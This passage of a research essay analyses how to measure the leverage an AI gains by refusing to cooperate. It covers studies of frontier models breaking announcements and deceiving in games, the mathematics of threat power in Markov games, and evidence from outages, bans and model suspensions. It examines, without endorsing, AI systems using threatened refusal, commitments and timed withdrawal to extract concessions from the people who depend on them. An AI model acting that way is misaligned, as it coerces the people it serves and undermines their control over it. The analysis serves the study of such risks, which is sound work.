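Evidence on current models mostly concerns whether they do what they say they will do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, a model privately stated its intention, announced an action to the group, and then acted. When models departed from their announcements, they had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 percent of the departures were already in the private plan.

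The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and depart from nearly all its announcements in another. Some models also treated announcements as binding while others treated them as non-binding, which produced gaps in their payoffs from the first round. A town could not safely assume that an AI that was honest in one setting would carry out a threat in another.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models readily break public promises when it serves their interests. The researchers assigned the promises, and they argue that models willing to break them would probably also break promises they chose to make. This is uncertain, since a model might treat its own promises as more binding.

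Individual exchanges in *From Apology to Action* (2026) vary in the same way. Gemini wrote that it would cooperate in the next round, and both players then did. Claude proposed cooperation in one exchange, then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation. This last case suggests that a model may misunderstand its own proposal, so a broken commitment is not necessarily deliberate deception.

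A model may also be unable to do what it says it will. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that make promises their deployment gives them no means of keeping. A threat can be empty for the same reason. An AI that warns it will refuse to cooperate next month might not remember the warning by then, or might not control whether the service continues.

These experiments test promises and announced actions, which involve different incentives from threats. A model often gains by breaking a promise to cooperate, but it usually loses something by carrying out a threat to refuse. A model that follows its immediate interests would therefore tend to break promises and to back down when carrying out a threat would hurt it. One that treats its announcements as binding would keep its promises and carry out its threats, making it more trustworthy in ordinary dealings and giving it more leverage in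 a dispute.

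## The cost of computing the measure

If we know how the world works and hold the AI's behavior fixed, calculating a withdrawal loss is an ordinary planning task. It takes much more computation as we add goals, people and strategic threats. Even so, computing the loss is often easier than estimating the inputs, because people rarely have good data on what happens when their AI refuses.

### Two planning problems

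Once we fix the AI's conduct, only one player in the Markov game still has choices to make. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, note that dynamic programming can then solve the problem exactly, given a model of the environment. One common method, value iteration, starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

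Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$. Each pass extends people's planning by one step. We run the procedure once for the world where the AI cooperates and once for the world where it refuses, then subtract. The clinic gets 10 a day from its AI, or 7 a day from the radiologist after a one-off cost of 5, with a discount rate of 0.9:

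| Passes | AI cooperates | AI refuses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 19 | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 40.6 | 24.5 |
| 50 | 99.5 | 64.6 | 34.8 |
| No limit | 100 | 65 | 35 |

After $k$ passes, the error in each value is at most $\gamma^k$ times the largest possible total. To guarantee an error of at most 1 percent of that total takes 44 passes at a discount rate $\gamma$ of 0.9 and 459 at 0.99.

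Each pass goes through every state, action and possible next state, so it takes about $|S|^2|A|$ multiplications for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million per pass. At a discount rate of 0.99, the passes for both worlds take about 9 billion multiplications in total, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

The measure is hard to compute because the number of states grows quickly with the number of parts. A plant with 20 pumps, each either working or broken, has over a million states, and one with 30 has over a billion. The number of possible refusals can grow in the same way. If twelve AI systems might refuse in any combination, there are $2^{12} - 1 = 4{,}095$ refusal problems to solve.

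### More goals and more people

Measuring the range of goals people could reach requires a separate calculation for each goal, because each has its own best policy. For ten people with 100 possible goals each, that means 1,000 calculations in each world. People also affect one another's chances, so the calculations have to account for combinations of their actions. If each of the ten has five possible actions, every state has almost 10 million combinations.

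Heitzig and Potham designed their 2025 calculation to avoid finding an equilibrium, in which everyone's policy is a best response to everyone else's. There may be several equilibria, with no obvious way to choose among them. They first work out how each person would pursue each goal, given fixed beliefs about other people and the cautious assumption that the AI will take the worst action it has not ruled out. They then calculate the AI's policy and each person's actual chance of success.

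In a world that never returns to an earlier state, backward induction can compute the measure by starting from the final states and visiting each state once. For larger worlds, reinforcement learning has been proposed. The measure is a sum with a separate term for each goal, so one can estimate it from a random sample of goals.

This calculation is easier when the AI refuses, because we already know its policy. But it is questionable to assume that people's beliefs stay fixed after a refusal, since they would watch how others were coping and adjust their plans.

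### Empowerment

Computing empowerment means searching for the most informative frequencies of action sequences. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts with equal frequencies and repeats two steps:

$$D(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s' \mid a)}{q(s')}, \qquad p(a) \leftarrow \frac{p(a)\,2^{D(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,2^{D(b)}}$$

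Here $a$ is a sequence of actions, $p(a)$ is its frequency, and $q(s')$ is the overall probability of ending in state $s'$. $D(a)$ measures how distinctive the results of $a$ are. The second step makes sequences with more distinctive results more frequent.

Suppose residents can set the water pressure to normal, which always works, or to high, which works half the time and otherwise gives normal pressure. If they choose each setting equally often, the resulting pressure carries 0.311 bits of information about their choice. $D$ is 0.415 for normal and 0.208 for high, so the first pass reduces the frequency of high from 50 to 46 percent. Further passes reduce it to 40 percent, where $D$ is 0.322 for both settings, so the residents' empowerment is 0.322 bits.

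The main obstacle is the number of sequences, because each pass has to cover every sequence and every state it could lead to. With five actions, there are 125 sequences of three steps but about 244 million sequences of twelve. With a complete list of sequences and known probabilities, the search can't get stuck short of the true maximum, because mutual information is a concave function of the frequencies. Heitzig and Potham call empowerment hard to compute, and they describe the search in a closely related version as non-convex, which would mean that it could get stuck.

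Two approximations avoid the full computation. Du and colleagues (2020) measured how widely the final states vary when a person acts at random. Myers and colleagues (2024) used contrastive learning, which trains a model to distinguish matching examples from mismatched ones. The first method can count randomness as control, since a river that floods unpredictably also produces varied final states. The second depends on its training data, which may contain few examples of life after an AI stops cooperating.

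### Threats between two parties and among many

If the parties can choose their threats, we have to solve a game instead of a planning problem. Chen and colleagues, in the May 2026 version of their paper, calculate threat power in Markov games where the parties can pay each other. For a coalition $I$, they repeatedly apply

$$V_I(s) \leftarrow \max_{a_I}\, \min_{a_{\bar I}}\, \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,U_I(s,a,s') + \gamma V_I(s')\,\big]$$

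where $a_I$ is the coalition's joint action, $a_{\bar I}$ is everyone else's, and $U_I$ is the coalition's total reward minus everyone else's. Each update therefore requires solving a small zero-sum game in every state.

For two parties, this takes little extra computation. Nash's solution for variable threats requires only solving a planning problem, to find the largest total payoff they could achieve together, and finding the value of one zero-sum game.

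With more parties, Chen and colleagues define two values. One of them, HS-S, is named after Harsanyi and Shapley and uses an auxiliary game for each coalition, in which the coalition plays against everyone else over the whole future. It then averages the coalitions' threat powers as in a one-shot game. With $n$ parties there are $2^n - 1$ coalitions, or 4,095 for twelve parties. Since opposing coalitions have equal and opposite threat powers, solving 2,048 games is enough, but the number still doubles with each added party.

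Coco-S treats each state as a one-shot game whose payoffs include the value of whatever comes next. It calculates the parties' values in every state and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. A solution always exists. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unique for two parties, for three parties with two states, and for any game that meets a technical condition. They conjecture that every game meets this condition, and more than 2,500 random games with three or four parties did.

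The two values are always equal for two parties but can differ for three or more, because HS-S allows threats to last forever while in Coco-S they last for one step. In the paper's simplest example, one party decides whether to leave things as they are or make a permanent change. We can take that party to be an AI. Under the present arrangement everyone gets 0. The change would give the AI and the north of the town 1 per period each and cost the south 2. With a discount rate of ½, the values are:

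| | AI | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-S | 1.33 | 0.33 | −1.67 |
| Coco-S | 1.25 | 0.50 | −1.75 |

The AI and the south can together deny the north its gain. The north's threat power is 0 if they can threaten to do so permanently, and 0.5 if they can threaten only a one-period delay, after which the north gets its usual value. HS-S therefore suits an AI that can commit to refusing permanently, and Coco-S suits one that can hold out for only one period at a time.

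The disagreement can be larger. In one test, three players had to pass one another on a grid to reach their goals. The player who started nearest her goal was the strongest under both methods, but her position was worth 161.6 under HS-S and 185.9 under Coco-S, out of a total of about 286. In a four-player grid game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two methods agreed exactly.

### Sampling coalitions

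Instead of solving a game for every coalition, one can draw a coalition size at random, then a coalition of that size, and average the weighted results of many draws. For HS-S, Chen and colleagues give the number of draws as

$$m = \frac{2n^2 R^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2n|S|}{\delta}$$

where $R$ is the largest reward any party can receive in one step, $\varepsilon$ is the error we are willing to accept, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Suppose there are two states, $R$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 5 percent. The formula requires about 198,000 draws for twelve parties, far more than the 4,095 coalitions that exist. For thirty parties it requires 1.4 million, compared with over a billion coalitions.

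The proof understates how much a single draw can vary, because the method multiplies the threat power of a one-party coalition by $n/2$. Correcting for this roughly doubles the number of draws needed for thirty parties, but that number still grows approximately as $n^2$.

Chen and colleagues did not use enough draws in their own test to obtain this guarantee. They drew a fixed 3,000 coalitions in a game with two states and twelve parties. Three of the parties could each block a change that would give eight parties 1 per period and the other four −2. The sampled results are averages over ten runs:

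| | HS-S | Coco-S |
|---|---|---|
| Time for exact calculation | 160 seconds | 386 seconds |
| Time with sampling | 101 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Largest error in any value | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Sampling reduced the time by a little over a third, a modest saving, as expected when 3,000 draws replace a list of about 4,100 coalitions. The draws should include only about 1,500 different coalitions, so a program that stored and reused its results could save more time. Sampling would be most useful with many more parties, which the test did not cover.

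### Why estimation may be harder than computation

All these methods require an estimate of what would happen after a refusal, but a town whose AI has always worked has no record of one. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound on the error from evaluating a policy with a learned model. One part of the bound comes from errors in the model, and the other from the difference between that policy and the one used to collect the data. Residents who leave the controls to the AI are following a very different policy from the one they would need after a refusal, so they would learn little from another year of normal operation about how well they could cope.

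Subtraction also magnifies errors. If cooperation is worth 100 and the backup 85, an error of 1 percent in each can shift the loss of 15 by up to 1 + 0.85 = 1.85, or about 12 percent. The problem gets worse as the alternative improves:

| Value after a refusal | Loss | Largest shift from 1% errors | Shift as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 1.60 | 4% |
| 85 | 15 | 1.85 | 12% |
| 95 | 5 | 1.95 | 39% |
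| 99 | 1 | 1.99 | 199% |

These are worst cases, in which the two errors go in opposite directions. If an analyst overvalues water and both values are 1 percent too high as a result, the loss is also only 1 percent too high. Analysts should therefore use the same assumptions about rainfall, prices and demand in both worlds.

Choosing the best alternative from uncertain estimates causes a different error. Suppose the AI's cooperation is worth 100 and two backups are each worth 85, but an analyst's estimate of each backup is equally likely to be 80 or 90. The higher of the two estimates will average 87.5, so the loss will appear to be 12.5 instead of 15. Comparing more alternatives makes this bias worse.

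Small errors in a model can also accumulate over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* proves a general bound on the resulting difference in value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true process and the model differ by at most $\kappa$ in total variation at each step, then

$$|V - V'| \le \frac{\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This follows from replacing the true process with the model one step at a time. Each replacement misdirects at most $\kappa$ of the probability, and the misdirected part can lose at most all the remaining value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Summing the discounted losses over all steps gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

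With a step error of 0.01 and a discount rate $\gamma$ of 0.99, the bound is 0.01/0.0001 = 100. Total value always lies between 0 and 100, so this bound adds no information. The bound is informative only if the step error is smaller than $1-\gamma$.

Lobel and Parr show that bounds of this kind are too pessimistic because they can count the same probability as going astray more than once. If the rewards are correct and only the transition probabilities are wrong, their tighter bound is

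$$|V - V'| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\kappa)}$$

For the same figures, this gives about 49.7. No general bound can be tighter, because an error this large can occur. Suppose a service never fails, but the model includes a 1 percent chance of permanent failure at each step. Its calculated value is then about 50.3 instead of 100, an error of about 49.7.

Even this improved bound is far too loose to establish a loss of 15. To guarantee that each value is accurate to within 1, the step error would have to be about 0.0001. Estimating a 1 percent daily risk of failure with a standard error that small would take about a million days of data. Errors in rewards matter much less. If each day's reward is wrong by 0.01 and the transition probabilities are right, the total is wrong by at most 1.

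Actual errors are often much smaller than these bounds, since they don't all push in the worst direction. But people may use the same faulty model to prepare for a refusal. Lobel and Parr show that the plan that is best according to a model can fall short of the best possible plan by up to twice the bound.

### What the shortcuts give up

A coarse model groups similar states together. For the plant with 20 pumps, recording only how many are working reduces over a million states to 21. That is reasonable if the pumps are interchangeable, but it would miss a serious loss if one of them supplied the hospital.

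Sometimes an analyst needs only bounds on the loss, which don't require a complete solution. Any plan people could carry out after the AI stops cooperating sets a minimum on what they can attain without it, and so a maximum on their loss. If the engineers can deliver 60 by hand and cooperation is worth 100, the loss is at most 40. To find a minimum loss, the analyst can solve an easier version of the problem, such as one where pumps never break. If people could attain only 90 even then, the loss is at least 10. From these bounds, the analyst can predict that residents would accept a demand to give up 5 and reject a demand to give up 50, but not whether they would give up 25.

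Planning over a short horizon takes less computing and lets fewer errors accumulate. But at a discount rate of 0.99, looking only 100 steps ahead can leave out up to 37 percent of the total value. It could also miss the entire loss from an AI that plans pipe maintenance, whose refusal does no damage for a year. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for strategic threats, in which a threat lasts for a chosen number of steps. They expect the results to approach HS-S as that number grows, but they have not shown when the calculation converges or has a unique answer.

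Drills in which people switch the AI off give direct evidence about the refusal world, but only for the conditions and length of time they test. A week-long drill in the town would end before the engineers got organised, so it would suggest a yearly loss twice as large as the lasting loss. A drill can also make a refusal look easier to cope with than it would be, because the engineers know when it will start and can turn the AI back on in an emergency. Drills also measure what people actually achieve, which may be less than the best they could do. Regular drills would narrow that gap by giving the engineers practice, which would also reduce the town's dependence on the AI.

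## Estimates from outages, bans and replacements

When an outage or a ban suddenly cuts people off from an AI service, researchers can compare what they do next with the behavior of similar people who still have access. The cause is a technical fault or a government's decision rather than a refusal by the AI, but users still find out how well they can manage without it.

These studies usually count activity, such as changes to a program or share trades. In the formula $L = S(p-q) + k$, these counts give some information about $p-q$ (how much less people achieve without the AI), but much less about $S$ (the value of what they failed to achieve) or $k$ (the cost of switching to something else).

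### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and users in Italy lost access for four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the effect on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria and France, over 8,000 in all. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half over the first two working days of the block.

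That figure is uncertain. These users released something on only about 2.4 percent of days, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly a tenth to a fall of nine-tenths. Their total activity did not change significantly, and neither did their releases over the next three working days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this analysis with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. Overall, Italian users were about as likely as before to produce something on a given day, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 4 percent. But they became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug. Users with newer accounts became about 10 percent more likely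 to produce something over the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing beginners down, or it may simply have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, reached a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian users' output of new projects, code changes and proposed changes fell by 6.4 percent relative to the other countries, or roughly 0.4 actions a week for an average user. Their use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4 percent. Output fell most among beginners, who had seemed to benefit in the four-day study.

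Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a period to show the effect, because software goes through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. If they are right, the weekly loss grew during the first month, whereas in the town it shrank as people adapted. The two studies also define output differently, so the length of the period may not fully explain why their results disagree.

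Both studies average over everyone, including people who never used ChatGPT. If a third of Italian users relied on it and the rest were unaffected, an average fall of 6.4 percent would mean a fall of about 19 percent for that third.

During the ban, people in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code, and the chatbots Claude and Bard. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, also jumped within days. A measure of withdrawal loss should reflect how good substitutes like Copilot are. But someone who gets round the ban still has ChatGPT, which wouldn't be possible if the AI itself refused, so evasion makes the ban look less harmful than a refusal would be. Bonabi and colleagues tested for both switching and evasion and concluded that neither had much effect on their estimates.

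The ban also affected office work. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same firms. The Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts. A lack of company news can't easily explain the difference, because both groups followed the same firms.

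### ChatGPT outages and investors

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on it. According to their university, SMU in Singapore, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6 percent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The effect was stronger for firms that had just released news, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Prices also fluctuated less, which suggests that fewer people were trading on new information.

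Investors do not seem to have replaced ChatGPT within a few hours when it went down. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a separate study in which private investors' trades had begun to follow the opinions an AI would draw from company information, but stopped following them during outages.

It is harder to say whether anyone lost by this. An investor who waits until the evening to buy a share may be no worse off, and someone who trades on better information often gains at another investor's expense. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that investors' opinions differed more during outages, and argues that ChatGPT leads private investors to overreact together. If so, some of them might do better without it.

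In an earlier working paper with the same title, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) used the change in each firm's trading volume during outages to measure how heavily its investors used AI. This measure resembles an index of dependence, but it shows how much people's behaviour changes when the AI stops, not how much they would give up to keep it.

### Writing software and running it

More recent outages provide evidence about programmers who use newer tools. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared it with automated trading on Ethereum, a blockchain. Ethereum's public ledger records when someone releases a new trading program and when an existing one trades. The table shows how many accounts released a new trading program after an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, relative to the number Wu's model predicts without an outage.

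| Day | Releases relative to normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

The second dip makes sense if the outage interrupted work that programmers would have finished two days later. The shortfall over the first three days added up to 0.85 of a normal day's releases, and the rebound on the last day recovered 0.23. Releases over all four days were about 15 percent below normal, although one of Wu's two methods for calculating the uncertainty gives a range that includes zero change.

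The same people released other kinds of programs at close to the normal rate, so a general problem with Ethereum is an unlikely explanation. On Base, a related blockchain, some measures of new releases fell, but the number of new trading programs did not change when Wu combined the outages of all AI providers.

Programs that were already running mostly carried on. The most common kind of trade, which exploits price differences between markets, continued at 99% of its usual rate. Trades that seize the collateral of borrowers in difficulty were much rarer during outages, but their timing didn't fit a simple effect of the outage, and Wu does not settle on a cause.

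If an AI only writes software, much of the loss from its refusal may therefore come later, as with the AI that plans the town's pipe maintenance. Wu's data cannot show how good the alternatives were, because the ledger doesn't record which programmers used AI or whether they switched to another provider.

People can also keep some of what they gain from an AI. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. The staff kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, perhaps because they had learned better routines. Using the AI seems to have raised their $V_{\text{refuse}}$, whereas some of the colonoscopy evidence suggests that skills fade with AI use.

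Researchers can also withhold AI deliberately. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them faster. The tools have since changed too much for the 19 percent figure to describe current ones. But the mistaken belief is relevant to leverage, because people who overestimate an AI might make concessions to keep it even if it doesn't help them.

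### The US government's order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to drop terms that limited how the military could use its technology. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, he told agencies to "immediately cease" all use but allowed six months to phase it out. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff in December, told them it was disabling the service but would preserve their user history.

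FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and *Secret Service ditches Anthropic’s Claude* describe what several agencies did next. NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot As Federal Agencies Retreat* (2026) reports the State Department's choice of replacement, based on an internal memo that Reuters obtained.

| Agency | Use of Claude | Replacement | Reported difficulty |
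|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini | Switching "proceeded easily" |
| Secret Service | Generating code | Other models in the same application | "Easy to change out" |
| State Department | A chatbot for thousands of staff | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Little, since the chatbot could run on several models |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | Unclear | Unclear |

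These accounts suggest that the switching cost $k$ was low where agencies had built their software to work with several models. They give less evidence about $q$, how well the replacements worked. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls GPT-4.1 outdated, so the State Department's staff may have received a worse service even though the change was quick. None of the accounts gives a measured loss of time, money or quality. The officials who described the switch as easy were carrying out a presidential order, which gave them a reason to play down any problems.

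The dispute is some evidence about leverage. By giving up Claude, the administration acted as though losing it would be less bad than accepting Anthropic's terms. This is weak evidence of the actual loss, because the administration may also have wanted to make a political point, and most of the people who made the decision did not have to work without Claude themselves.

The break was not permanent for the whole government. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, expanded its agreement with Anthropic to offer agencies 40 percent off the price of using Claude models (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

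### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers reported a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Because Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later, while Mythos 5 returned only for a limited number of approved US organisations.

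The suspension covered these two models, and people could still use older or competing ones. Anthropic said that several of these, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities that prompted the order. If that is right, the alternatives were close to Fable 5 for that task, though not necessarily for others. Most customers had also had only three days to start relying on the new model. None of the coverage reports a measured loss. An estimate from this episode would probably understate what people would lose after using such a model for a year.

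Comparing users' work before and after the suspension would not measure the loss either, because the restored service was different. Anthropic added a filter that sends some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and temporarily limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that one group's debugging score for the model fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return, though nobody had independently verified that result. If it were accurate, customers would have lost much of the service even though the model was available again under the same name, which is closer to a partial refusal than to a return to normal.

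A week later Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions and charge for each use. After complaints it postponed the change from 8 to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Such a price change could provide better evidence than the suspension. If customers knowingly pay an extra 50 dollars a month to keep a model when they could use an older one at no extra cost, they expect to lose at least 50 dollars' worth a month without it. Because that figure is in dollars, we could compare it with the cost of a concession.

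### What these interruptions leave out

Each case informs a different part of the calculation:

| Case | What it informs | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Italian ban | $p-q$ over four days to four weeks | $S$, the value of the missing work |
| ChatGPT outages and trading | $p-q$ over a few hours | $S$, including whether less trading was a loss at all |
| Outages and new trading programs | The start of the curve $L(T)$ | $q$ and $k$, because switching is invisible |
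| Order to stop using Claude | $k$, from officials' accounts | $p-q$, the difference in how well the models worked |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Only that people had alternatives, so $q$ was above zero | $S$, $p-q$ and $k$ |

The longest interruption with a measured effect lasted four weeks. We can't multiply that effect by thirteen to estimate the effect of a year-long interruption, because over a year people might find better substitutes or run into problems that take more than four weeks to appear. Some users may also have put off switching because they expected the service to return.

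The measured interruptions also came without warning, so people might lose less from an announced withdrawal. The order to stop using Claude gave agencies up to six months, but without figures on their work before and after, we cannot tell how much the notice helped.

In every case people could still use another AI. Treasury engineers could move from Claude to Codex, much as the town's two water AIs could back each other up. We therefore can't infer from the difficulty of replacing one provider what would happen if all of them stopped together. That could happen without any agreement between AIs. In Wu's registry, 27 percent of the outages that affected developers and had a stated cause were attributed to the cloud services on which the providers' models ran, and several providers may use the same services. Only a small minority of outage reports gave a cause, however, so the true share could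 be quite different.

People who never used the service can lose too, and the comparisons may hide this. If an Italian programmer falls behind and holds up a colleague in France, output falls in both countries and the difference between them understates the total loss. Customers waiting for the finished program don't appear in the data. For a water plant, almost everyone affected would be missing from the data too, since residents drink the water without using the AI.

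Outages also aren't timed to do the most damage. Trading fell more during an outage for firms that had just released news, which suggests that outages of the same length can matter more on some days than on others. An AI that could choose when to refuse might pick one of those days, and the loss from an average outage would then understate its leverage.
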